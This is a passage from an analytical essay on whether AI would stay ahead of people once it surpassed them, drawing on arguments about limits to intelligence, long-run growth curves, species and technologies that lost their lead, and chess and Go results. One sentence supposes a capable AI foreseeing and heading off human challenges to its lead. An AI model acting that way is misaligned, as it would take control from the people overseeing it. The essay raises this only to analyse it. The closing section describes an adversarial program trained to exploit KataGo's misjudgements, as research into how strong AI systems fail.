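They use "complex system" to mean something like the weather or an economy. Its parts and their interactions change, its boundary with the environment shifts, a supply of energy keeps it from reaching equilibrium, and small differences can grow into large ones. Past data are a poor guide because the system has changed since it produced them. An anonymous review, Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), gives an example that supports the book's argument. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all the connections between them, yet they could not model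 the worm's behaviour.

The computer scientist William Rapaport (2024) disputes several of the steps in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He observes that the book repeatedly refers to "existing" or "known" mathematics. This supports a claim about what people can do now, but the conclusion that nobody could ever do it requires a proof that no other kind of model is possible. He also argues that AI researchers need to reproduce cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and understanding language, rather than the brain. Human intelligence varies, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. A self-driving car that has fewer serious accidents than human drivers is good enough even if nobody can prove that it will never crash.

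Landgrebe and Smith have replied that their argument does not depend on perfection. They hold that mathematics can describe only regularities, a limit they trace to the biological basis of human mathematical skill. That may explain why nobody can write down the equations of a mind. But evolution produced minds without equations, and developers who train a neural network do not write down how it should think either. Chalmers replied similarly to the claim that designers would need complete knowledge of the human mind. The second step therefore seems the weakest.

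The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, makes a related distinction between copying a particular system and producing another system of the same type. Meteorologists may be unable to predict exactly where a given hurricane will reach land, but they can simulate storms that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, if a particular person's brain could not be copied, that would be a problem for anyone hoping to upload their mind to a computer, but it would not prevent engineers from building a different, equally intelligent mind.

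Simon also questions the idea that people cope with complex systems in a way that computers cannot. If coping with a hurricane requires an accurate long-range model of it, people do not cope, and if rough forecasts are enough, computers already provide the best ones. He adds that training a neural network shows several features of a complex system, since the network's internal settings keep changing and the process can be close to chaotic. Landgrebe and Smith deny that software can be complex in their sense, however closely its output resembles that of a complex system.

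If their argument were correct, general AI would remain permanently below human capability. They accept that specialised AI can be very powerful, though, and expect it to transform daily life. A large enough collection of specialised systems could outperform people at most of their current tasks, even if no single system were generally intelligent. The argument would then establish a human advantage in handling new situations, which might be valuable but would be much narrower than the book's title suggests.

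### People as universal explainers

Astral Codex Ten challenges the book by citing the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. If quantum mechanics is sufficient to describe reality, then a quantum computer could emulate every physically possible process. That would include the processes in brains, so machines could in principle match them.

Deutsch also argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that machines could not exceed people in kind, because people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the ability to create explanations is universal in a similar way, and that humans already have it. If he is right, an AI could be faster than people and hold more in memory, but it could not have an explanation that people were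 incapable of understanding.

According to Deutsch, people have crossed a threshold that dogs have not, and there is no further threshold above people. This contradicts Vinge's idea of a "strongly superhuman" mind, which would be as far above us as we are above dogs.

Differences in speed and memory can account for a very large gap in capability, even if a person could in principle follow every step of a computer's work. Chalmers gives the example of a being that does the work of the Manhattan Project in a second. At one operation a second, a person working by hand would need 32 million years to follow what a chip running at 10¹⁵ operations a second does in one second. Being able to follow each step in principle would not help them finish before the computer or understand the result within a human lifetime.

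Deutsch's claim affects whether AI's lead over people would be permanent. If the gap consists only of speed and memory, people could in principle close it by adding both to themselves. Those additions would not be enough if machines can also have better kinds of thought.

The main evidence for the claim is that science has explained many things that once seemed beyond human understanding. But people might not notice an explanation they were unable to form. Universality in computing is also a precise mathematical property, and proofs show which machines have it, but nobody has defined explaining as precisely. The claim is a reasonable conjecture, but it seems unwise to treat it as an established limit.

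Genewein and colleagues consider almost the reverse possibility, that current machines cannot create new explanations, a limit they call the abstraction barrier. Language models learn from text in which people have already turned experience into concepts such as force and causality. The models may be able to combine those concepts with superhuman speed and memory but unable to form comparable ones from raw observations. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, argues that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts and that discovering them requires a being that experiences the world.

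To illustrate the barrier, they imagine training a modern model on as much text as today's models get, but with nothing in that text beyond pre-Newtonian science. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity. That seems right, but people who had only pre-Newtonian science did not reason their way there either. They needed more than two centuries of new instruments and measurements, and a fairer test would give the model those too.

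If the barrier is real, it would keep a single AI at about human level as long as developers relied on human concepts. Genewein and colleagues think large groups of such systems might still far exceed people. They also suggest that AI could learn to form concepts by interacting with the world, although slow experiments would then hold it back, as in Luuk's model.

### Energy, space and the speed of light

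Physics sets firmer limits, and we can estimate how far above the human brain they lie. The Landauer bound is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

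Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimated that a computer would probably need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second to do what the brain does, and that 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough. Dividing the Landauer figure by 10¹⁵ gives seven million, so it might seem that a 20-watt machine could do the work of seven million brains.

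That conclusion is wrong because the two numbers count different things. The first counts erased bits, while the second counts arithmetic operations on numbers many bits long. An ordinary circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has a thousand or more logic gates, most of which erase information. At a thousand erasures per operation, the seven million falls to about seven thousand. Using Carlsmith's range instead of his central figure, it could be anywhere from about 70 to 700,000. The brain also doesn't perform these operations, since Carlsmith was estimating what a computer would need to match its abilities.

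The actual number could be lower, because reliable circuits need more than the minimum energy. It could also be higher, because reversible computers, which are designed to avoid erasing information, are not subject to the bound in the same way. Under any of these assumptions, the physical limit is above what the brain achieves.

Current chips are much further from the Landauer bound. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second on 700 watts. If each operation erases a thousand bits, the bound would allow a chip to do over 200,000 times as many on the same power. Machines can also use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much as 50 million brains, so AI could surpass people while remaining far less efficient than they are.

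Genewein and colleagues also list two limits from more fundamental physics. Bremermann's limit caps how fast matter can compute at roughly 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information fits into a region with a given amount of energy. For an object with the mass and size of a brain, the bound is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Both limits are so far beyond anything engineers can build that they have no practical bearing on whether AI surpasses people.

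The speed of light limits how large a machine can be while its parts still work closely together. The fastest nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second and take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. Light covers 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine as wide as a small country could have signal delays no longer than a brain's. A machine the size of the Earth would need over 40 milliseconds to send a signal across, so it might work better as many separate minds than as one.

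These limits apply to every physical system, including people, and none of them lies at human level. They are less useful for predicting what a superintelligence could achieve. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell from these limits whether such a system could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Both outcomes depend more on how living things and the atmosphere work, and on how quickly anyone can move matter, than on the maximum speed of computation.

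### Hard problems and chaotic systems

Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that even an enormous advantage in computing power helps very little. Suppose someone wants to know whether any selection from a list of numbers adds up to a given total. A list of n numbers has 2ⁿ possible selections, so each extra number doubles the work of trying them all. If people using computers can manage a list of 60 this way, an AI with a million times their computing power can manage 80, since 2²⁰ is about a million.

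The AI would be permanently ahead at this task but might benefit little from its lead. Better methods can achieve more than better hardware. If the AI splits the list in half, works out the possible totals of each half and looks for a matching pair, it needs only about 2^(n/2) steps, ignoring sorting and the extra memory required. This raises the longest list it can handle from 60 numbers to about 120 with no additional computing power.

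Computer scientists do not know how far such shortcuts can go. The best-known open question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists think the answer is no. However, Genewein and colleagues note that limits of this kind often concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions are good enough for many practical purposes. A delivery company, for example, can use short routes for its vans without proving that they are the shortest. Computational hardness therefore reduces the value of raw computing power, but an AI could still gain a lot by finding better methods or approximations.

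Chaos is a stricter limit because no method of calculation can make up for missing information. In a chaotic system, a small error in measuring the starting state grows by a roughly constant factor in each period. A simple example is repeatedly doubling a number between 0 and 1 and dropping any whole part. Starting from 0.3, the next values are 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Someone who measured the starting value as 0.3001 would be wrong by 0.0001 at first and by 0.1024 after ten steps. A few steps later, the forecast would be no better than a guess.

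The number of steps that a forecaster can predict is about

log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error).

If the error doubles at each step and the largest acceptable error is 0.1, a starting error of 0.0001 allows a forecast of nine steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely allows 19 steps, and measuring it a million times more precisely allows 29. Every ten additional steps require another thousandfold improvement in precision, whoever makes the forecast. Errors grow at different rates in other chaotic systems, but the length of the forecast still increases only logarithmically with precision.

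No one can measure with unlimited precision. Suppose a ball bounces between pins, and each bounce multiplies any error in its position by five. Even if a forecaster knew the starting position to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the error would exceed 10 centimetres after 13 bounces. The research group AI Impacts argued more generally in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos puts some predictions out of reach of any intelligence.

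This limit applies equally to people, who are still well short of it in most fields. A better forecaster could gather more data, simulate a system more accurately and judge its own uncertainty better. Many useful forecasts also don't require following every detail. For example, average rainfall in July can be predicted much further ahead than the weather on a particular day. And an AI that can act on a system may not have to predict it far ahead, just as a cyclist stays upright by making small corrections without knowing in advance where every bump will be.

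Chaos weakens scenarios in which a superintelligence defeats everyone by foreseeing each of their moves and planning far ahead. It would have to observe and adjust as people do, though perhaps much faster. Its lead over people might be small in long-range weather forecasting but remain large in bridge design, where engineers deliberately choose structures that behave predictably.

### The theoretical upper bound

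The limits so far concern particular resources or tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are both among the co-authors of *From AGI to ASI*, proposed a formal measure of general intelligence in 2007 that makes it possible to define a maximum. Their score is the performance of an agent across all environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more:

score(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

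Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which includes a task and a rule for rewarding success at it. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's counts for about a thousandth as much.

Hutter's AIXI is a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives simpler hypotheses higher initial probabilities, using the same weights as the score, and updates the probabilities as observations come in. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward, including actions that increase reward only by helping it learn. Suppose one hypothesis is that a lamp lights whenever someone presses a button, and another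 adds an exception to this rule and needs five more bits to describe. AIXI initially treats the first hypothesis as 32 times as probable as the second, but rules out the first as soon as someone presses the button and the lamp doesn't light.

No agent can do better than AIXI on average across these environments, although a specialised one can beat it in a particular environment. AIXI would also have to learn from evidence, so it would make some mistakes in predicting what comes next, though the fewest possible on average. For example, if a million explanations are equally likely and each observation has only two possible outcomes, even a perfect reasoner needs about 20 observations to single out the right one. A more intelligent scientist could waste less data but could not make up for data that nobody has collected.

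The main difficulty is that nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out the calculation that defines it. Genewein and colleagues describe algorithms that approach it as they receive more computing power. Simple versions also show diminishing returns, with each equal gain in score needing much more computing than the last. The original theory also leaves AIXI out of the world it reasons about. AIXI considers only computable hypotheses, and it is not computable, so its hypotheses cannot include itself or another AIXI. More recent work extends the theory to agents that are part of their environment and interact with others like themselves.

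We also cannot use the score to measure how far people are from the maximum. It is uncomputable, and its weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. In theory, the choice of language changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may matter in practice. Most of the environments in the sum are also of no interest to anyone, so a machine could come closer to AIXI by getting better at artificial puzzles without getting any better at running a hospital.

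Still, the theory helps with the question of a ceiling, because it describes a continuous range of possible agents with no special point at the human level. Genewein and colleagues also think it gives some reason to believe current methods could go a long way, since training a model to predict huge amounts of varied data resembles the way AIXI learns. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and point out that today's models still struggle with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

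### Where progress could stop

Even if the ultimate limits are far above people, AI may never get close to them. The philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes several places where progress could level off. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, lists six, here from the highest to the lowest:

- The limits of intelligence itself. Even an optimal reasoner would need experiments, would lose games whose rules favour the other side and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
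- The limits of intelligence for a given amount of resources. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and it would take a very long time to reach many of the others.
- The limits of a type of hardware. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- The limits of a type of algorithm. The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of the same computing power than some other design.
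- The limits of training data. An otherwise very intelligent system might lack skills that depend on context or on knowledge that people cannot put into words.
- Earlier limits. Progress might stall because of weaknesses in the AI that began the process.

Only the first of these is strictly a ceiling. The second is almost as firm while AI stays in one solar system. The other four would last until someone developed a different kind of chip or algorithm, collected the missing data or started again from a better system. Such a plateau might last months or centuries, and it would look the same as a permanent ceiling to people living through it.

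Ord describes levelling off with the equation dA/dt = f(A) − g(A), where A is capability, f is the rate at which AI would otherwise improve and g is a damping effect. At first g is negligible, but it grows faster than f, and improvement stops when the two are equal. The damping may come from running out of possible improvements, as when a chip design approaches the best that silicon allows. It may also come from the difficulty of managing a larger and more complicated system, which could halt progress while the system was still far from optimal. Ord treats a minimum time for each round of self-improvement separately, because it limits how fast capability grows rather than the level it can reach.

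He criticises the assumption that an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence itself. An explosion could stop well below those limits, and two explosions could stop at different levels. The lower entries on his list matter most for the comparison with people because they could plausibly lie near the human level. A system that learned mainly from human writing might level off there for lack of other data, and parity could then last for decades, contrary to the argument that it would be brief. A system that stalled under its own complexity might stall above or below the human level, and the laws of physics and logic do not determine which.

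## The record of compounding growth in life and technology

Physics allows capabilities far above the human level, but it gives little indication of how fast anything might reach them or whether a leader that got there would stay there. Several researchers have looked to past growth for an answer. Life on Earth and the human economy have both grown enormously over very long periods, and some of the curves fitted to that growth reach infinity this century, one of them on a date that has just passed.

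### Milestones in the history of life

The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry drew up the best-known list of turning points in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They looked for events that changed how living things store and pass on information, and many of these joined independent units into a larger whole. Their list includes the first chromosomes, cells with a nucleus, animals and plants, insect colonies and human language.

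On rough current dates, cells with a nucleus appeared about two billion years after the first life, animals a little over a billion years after that, and language some 600 million years after animals. These shrinking gaps look like steady acceleration only if we leave out chromosomes and the genetic code, which are also on the list. Both arose very early, probably before the oldest clear fossils. If we include them, evolution began with a burst of transitions, then went more than a billion years without one, and only later sped up.

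Ray Kurzweil bases his "law of accelerating returns" on a longer list of the same kind. According to Fisher and Severini, he traces the law from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to a merger of human and artificial intelligence that he expects in the mid-2040s. His best-known chart plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one, on logarithmic axes. The points lie close to a straight line, so the gap after each milestone is roughly a fixed fraction of its age.

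Critics object that anyone who remembers the recent past in more detail than the distant past will get this line. Suppose a historian picks one event from ten billion years ago, one from a billion, one from a hundred million, and so on down to ten years ago. The gap after each event is then 90% of that event's age, and the points form a perfect line whatever the events were. A historian who did the same in 1500 would have drawn the same line, with the acceleration peaking in 1500. Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists compiled by other people, which removes his own bias but not any bias that all the compilers shared.

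Changing a single date in such a list can also destroy the pattern. According to Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), François Meyer may have been the first person to propose a law of accelerating evolution, in 1947. His data from human history were four dates when he thought development had sped up: 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and 1750. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each about 40% as long as the one before. Continuing the pattern gives another upswing around 2010 and infinitely many by about 2180. If we replace 1100 with the arrival of printing in Europe around 1450, the last gap is only 15% as long as the one before it, and the gaps no longer shrink at a steady rate.

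*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses estimates that the largest animal brain has doubled in size about every 34 million years since animals became common in the fossil record, 550 million years ago. That is about 16 doublings, or a roughly 65,000-fold increase. This growth compounds, but at a steady rate. The estimates also describe only the largest brain at any given time, and bacteria still thrive without brains. The maximum would tend to rise even if lineages changed size at random, because some would drift upwards.

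### Population and world output

Economists have better data than this, at least for recent centuries, and a mechanism for growth. In 1993, Michael Kremer built a model on the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. A larger population has more inventors, and everyone benefits from what each of them finds. Until about two centuries ago, better technology mostly led to more people and left the average person about as poor as before.

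Two assumptions are enough to make growth accelerate. If population P rises in proportion to technology A, and each person adds to technology at a rate g, so that dA/dt = gPA, then both grow at the rate gP, which is hyperbolic growth. Kremer found that this matched the record. As Ord summarises the result, the growth rate had been roughly proportional to population.

Kremer also tested the idea without fitting a curve, by comparing regions that had been isolated from each other. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia and Tasmania from Eurasia and Africa, and from each other. If more people produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them. Eurasia and Africa had advanced furthest, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, in order of size. This supports the mechanism, although there were only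 a few regions and they differed in other ways, such as which animals people could domesticate.

Hanson, an economist, reads the same history as a series of steady exponentials, each much faster than the last. He calls them growth modes. To join two modes x and y, he uses the formula

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a),

where a large value of a gives a sudden switch and a value near 0 gives a very gradual one. He then chose the starting sizes, growth rates and values of a that gave the smallest squared errors on a logarithmic scale. His preferred version has three modes:

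| Mode | Doubling time | When it became the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's curve had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. The comparison is a little unfair because his curve has eight adjustable parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three.

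Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before it. If a fourth mode repeated one of the earlier jumps, the world economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The range that Hanson calls "remarkably precise" is narrow because it is based on only three jumps. One of those compares the growth of human output with the growth of animal brains. Even if the next jump came from the same distribution as those three, it would have a 50% chance of falling outside their range. In a later version with the same title, Hanson (2000) wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

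His model has also fit growth poorly since. It gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% that year, halfway between their two rates. Roodman notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only 3.7% a year.

Roodman himself fitted a hyperbola with random shocks. In simplified form, the growth rate of world output y is

s·yᴮ + δ + random shocks,

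where s sets the overall speed and δ covers gains and losses that do not depend on size. B measures how strongly growth depends on size. The shocks allow for accidents, such as an epidemic that delays an invention by centuries. Roodman looked for the values that made the actual series since 10,000 BC most probable, and found B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by nearly half. The fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, and it puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

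That last figure is a real probability only if the equation is right, and recent data suggest that it is not. In a hyperbola of this kind, growth T years before the end is 1/(B × T) a year, so in 2020, 27 years before 2047, the world economy should have been growing by about 6.7%. It had been growing at little more than half that rate for two decades. *Hyperbolic growth*, a short post on the history of output, also shows the slowdown by listing how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0. The first took 1,000 years, the next about 600, and later ones 200, 100 and 40, until output doubled in only 15 years up to 1975. The next doubling took 20 years, and the one after that has taken longer.

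Roodman does not expect infinite output either. He points out that standard growth theory produces steady growth only if economists assume it, while acceleration follows easily from how ideas spread. He therefore thinks the steady growth of the last two centuries may be the real puzzle. In his view, the world economy is less stable than it looks and could speed up, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse if it used up some essential resource.

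A third reading of the data is that growth does not compound. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) found that total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labour and capital used to produce it, rises by roughly equal amounts in equal periods, so its percentage growth rate slowly falls. These amounts increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930, and stayed roughly constant in between. Economists have therefore described overlapping stretches of history as a single hyperbola, a series of exponentials and a series of straight lines, each of which implies a different future.

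The ancient data cannot settle which is right. Hanson took his output series from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred it from population estimates because nobody recorded output in prehistory. For the period before 10,000 BC, Kremer and De Long both relied on three population figures from a single 1960 article. Hanson replaced them with two figures based on genetic evidence, about ten thousand people two million years ago and half a million at 750,000 BC. Most of the hunting era in his model rests on these two figures. Roodman's data may also be too smooth. Most of his observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his model's predictions, where only a fifth would fall if the model were correct, probably because historians fill gaps with smooth guesses that hide famines, plagues and collapses.

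### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The oldest and best known of these hyperbolas comes from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", an article that the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published in *Science* in November 1960. They argued that crowding slows population growth in most species because the animals compete for food. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger human population might instead get better at dealing with nature and grow faster.

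They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population over about two thousand years, using least squares, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99,

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until 2026.87, a date in mid-November 2026. Each time the remaining years halve, the population roughly doubles. The fit was close, with a typical deviation of about 7%.

The exact day was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the calculation had an error margin of five and a half years either way, according to Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026). But the equation was a serious attempt to describe the data. The table compares the equation's results with rounded estimates of the actual population.

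| Date | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

For three decades, the world had more people than the equation predicted. In 1987, the systems researcher Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The actual population fell below the prediction in about 1993, and the gap then grew very quickly. The error margin is too small to explain this gap. Changing only the end date, to the middle of 2032, still gives about 33 billion people today, four times the true number.

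The forecast failed because population growth slowed, and the slowdown began while the forecast still looked good. Growth was fastest in the early 1960s, according to UA.News' *Von Foerster’s 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026). As people became richer, healthier and better educated, they chose to have fewer children. Rhein-Zeitung's *Weltbevölkerungstag* gives the worldwide average as four children per woman in the mid-1970s and about 2.2 now. The United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in the 2080s. In Kremer's terms, the half of the loop in which more output led to more people had stopped working.

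Von Foerster and his colleagues wrote that to stop the growth, society would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or a little over two children per family. They thought it would be extraordinarily hard to set up a mechanism to do this. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, as IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026) reports, and outside China most of the fall happened without compulsion. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, argues that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected people to bring their numbers under control. That seems a fair reading of the article's last page. On this reading, the equation was a warning about what would happen if nothing changed, and no one can claim more than that for the later hyperbolas.

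The authors had a reason to trust their fit. They calculated that with the same method Charlemagne could have predicted the date of doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so they thought that by 1960 they could predict it to within about ten. The curve had described a hundred generations and its predictions seemed to be converging, but it was wrong within one more lifetime. They could not tell from the close fit whether families would go on behaving as they had.

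### Machines as the missing part of the loop

Some economists think AI could make growth accelerate again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes labour, capital and technology as "accumulable" over most of the last 10,000 years, meaning that extra output went into producing more of each. Labour stopped being accumulable when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. That would explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* makes the same point about research. If new ideas get harder to find, the number of researchers has to rise just to keep growth constant, and growth can accelerate only if extra output creates extra researchers.

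If AI systems could do a researcher's job, extra income could again increase the supply of labour, because companies could use it to run more copies of those systems. This increase would not depend on people choosing to have more children. Davidson asks whether this could push growth in world output above 30% a year by 2100, roughly ten times the recent rate.

This is a better argument than extending the old curve because it covers both what broke and what could replace it. But it rests on the strong assumption that machines will take over all the essential work, since any part left to people would become a bottleneck. Owners would also have to keep reinvesting. Parents in 1960 could afford to raise larger families than their grandparents but chose other things. The owners of machines might one day do the same, although competition between companies gives them a reason to continue that parents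 never had.

Earlier accelerations came from there being more people who knew more, so human capability grew along with the economy. If machines restored the loop by taking over the role people used to play, growth could continue while human capability stayed the same. The past acceleration is some evidence that a loop of this kind can run for a very long time, but it's not a precedent for one group leaving another behind.

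### Whether overtaken groups regain the lead

The dominant group of large land animals has changed at least twice after a mass extinction. Most large land animals were once synapsids, the group that includes mammals and their extinct relatives. About 252 million years ago, huge volcanic eruptions led to the worst mass extinction known. Over the following tens of millions of years, the archosaurs, the group that includes crocodiles and dinosaurs, became the largest animals on land. Mammals lived alongside the dinosaurs for more than 150 million years, and the biggest were about the size of a badger. They showed no sign of catching up in size until an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and killed every dinosaur except the birds. Within a few million years, mammals were the largest land animals.

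The synapsids thus lost their lead and regained it about 180 million years later, although an observer midway through that period would have had good reason to call the dinosaurs' lead permanent. Mammals regained it because an outside shock hit the dinosaurs harder. Most groups that lost a lead have not recovered it. Brachiopods, which look similar to clams, were among the most common animals on the sea floor before the same volcanic extinction. True clams and their relatives overtook them afterwards and are still far ahead.

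A group that dies out can't come back. Modern humans were living in what is now Israel about 100,000 years ago, but the later remains there are Neanderthal, which suggests that the first group left or died out. Modern humans returned, and by about 40,000 years ago the Neanderthals had disappeared everywhere. The advantage in that region may have shifted between the two groups more than once before the Neanderthals' extinction made modern humans' advantage permanent.

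The horse is the most common comparison from the history of technology. In the United States, the number of horses and mules rose through the nineteenth century even as railways spread, because horses carried the extra goods to and from the stations. The number peaked at roughly 26 million in the 1910s, then fell to only about 3 million by 1960 as cars, lorries and tractors replaced them. Economists use this case to discuss wages after full automation, but it also helps explain how a lead becomes lasting. A horse in 1960 was about as strong as a horse in 1860, while engineers had improved the engine every few years, so horses had no way to catch up once engines were ahead.

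People did go back from engines to animals when they lost the supplies that engines need. In the early 1990s, Cuban farmers returned to ploughing with oxen on a large scale after the collapse of the Soviet Union deprived them of cheap fuel and spare parts. The oxen had not improved, and farmers kept relying on them only as long as the shortage made it worthwhile.

The horse is an imperfect stand-in for people because horses could not use engines, design them or decide how many to build. Competitors that can copy from the leader have a better record. American manufacturers built more electric cars than petrol cars in 1900. Petrol cars overtook them within a few years and stayed ahead for about a century, until engineers put lithium batteries developed for portable electronics into cars. Electric cars now make up the great majority of new cars sold in Norway. China had the world's largest economy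 until the United States overtook it in the late nineteenth century. After adopting foreign technology on a huge scale, China again had the largest economy in the 2010s, adjusted for price differences.

These cases refute the idea that an overtaken group never recovers. They cannot be used to estimate the probability of recovery, because writers choose examples that are famous or suit their argument, and adding more cases like the brachiopods or electric cars would change the proportion. The cases also concern body size, pulling power and national income, which have little in common with each other or with general intelligence.

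In these cases, leads lasted when the group behind had no way of improving quickly. They ended when a shock hit the leader harder or when the group behind could borrow what the leader had. People can borrow from AI, which counts in people's favour. However, in none of these cases could the leader foresee a challenge and plan to prevent it, as a sufficiently capable AI might.

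## Contests and tests between people and machines

In chess and Go, people and machines have competed under the same rules for decades. The results show how long the two sides were evenly matched and whether the side that fell behind ever caught up. Newer tests cover far more kinds of intellectual work, but their results go back only a few years.

### How long chess and Go stayed even

A beginner at chess has an Elo rating of about 800, and the highest rating any person has reached is 2882. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), programs took about 49 years to cross this range. They entered it by 1957 and left it in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902. The starting date is less certain because it comes from a diagram whose sources AI Impacts could not find.

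Better records of chess programs exist from 1984, when the best program on a Swedish rating list had 1631 points, roughly the strength of a club player. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* follows the list's yearly winners up to Shredder 9, which had passed the best human players by 2005. The winners' ratings rose by an average of nearly 60 points a year. At that rate, it would take about three and a half years for the best program to go from 100 points below the world champion to 100 points above.

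Matches suggest that parity lasted longer, about ten years, partly because IBM built a special chess computer before ordinary ones were fast enough to compete. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost to an improved version 3½–2½ in 1997. Three matches between leading players and commercial programs were drawn in 2002 and 2003. In 2006, a program on an ordinary computer beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, and there has been no major match since.

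Results below championship level were close for several years too. At the annual Aegon tournaments in The Hague, equal numbers of people and programs played each other. People won 84–60 in 1992, tied 114–114 in 1994 and lost 155–132 in 1995. In the last tournament, in 1997, they lost by three points out of 300.

The Elo rating gap between the best chess program and the best human player has only grown since 2006, when it was about 50 points, enough for the stronger side to score 57%. In late 2026, the leading program, Stockfish, is rated about 3650, while ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus* lists Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked human, at 2840. The Elo formula predicts that, with a gap of about 810 points, Carlsen would score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

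That prediction is rough, because programs get their ratings from games against each other, and rating lists disagree. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess programs, rates Stockfish at 4103 on its list for Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. Handicap games are a useful check because they do not depend on ratings. In 2016, the program Komodo gave Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, a different head start in each of four games. Komodo drew three and won the fourth.

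*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) found that AI took more than 30 years to cross that range, from before 1987 to 2017. AI was on par with the best players for a much shorter time. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March 2016, and beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0 in May 2017. By October, a new version was winning 89 games out of 100 against the one that had beaten Ke, a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months.

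Programs improved even faster at image recognition. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that they took three years to go from an untrained person's level to a trained person's at sorting photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection. This is a narrower range than beginner to champion, so the three times do not establish a trend. In all three cases, though, machines matched people and then surpassed them, as the compounding argument predicts.

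### The Go program that lost to an amateur

The clearest case of people beating a machine that had already surpassed them comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a free program that is stronger than any human player when it has enough time to search. They trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo, which did not change during the training. When the adversary planned a move, it predicted the reply by running KataGo's own neural network, so it could look for positions that KataGo would misjudge. Its training took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

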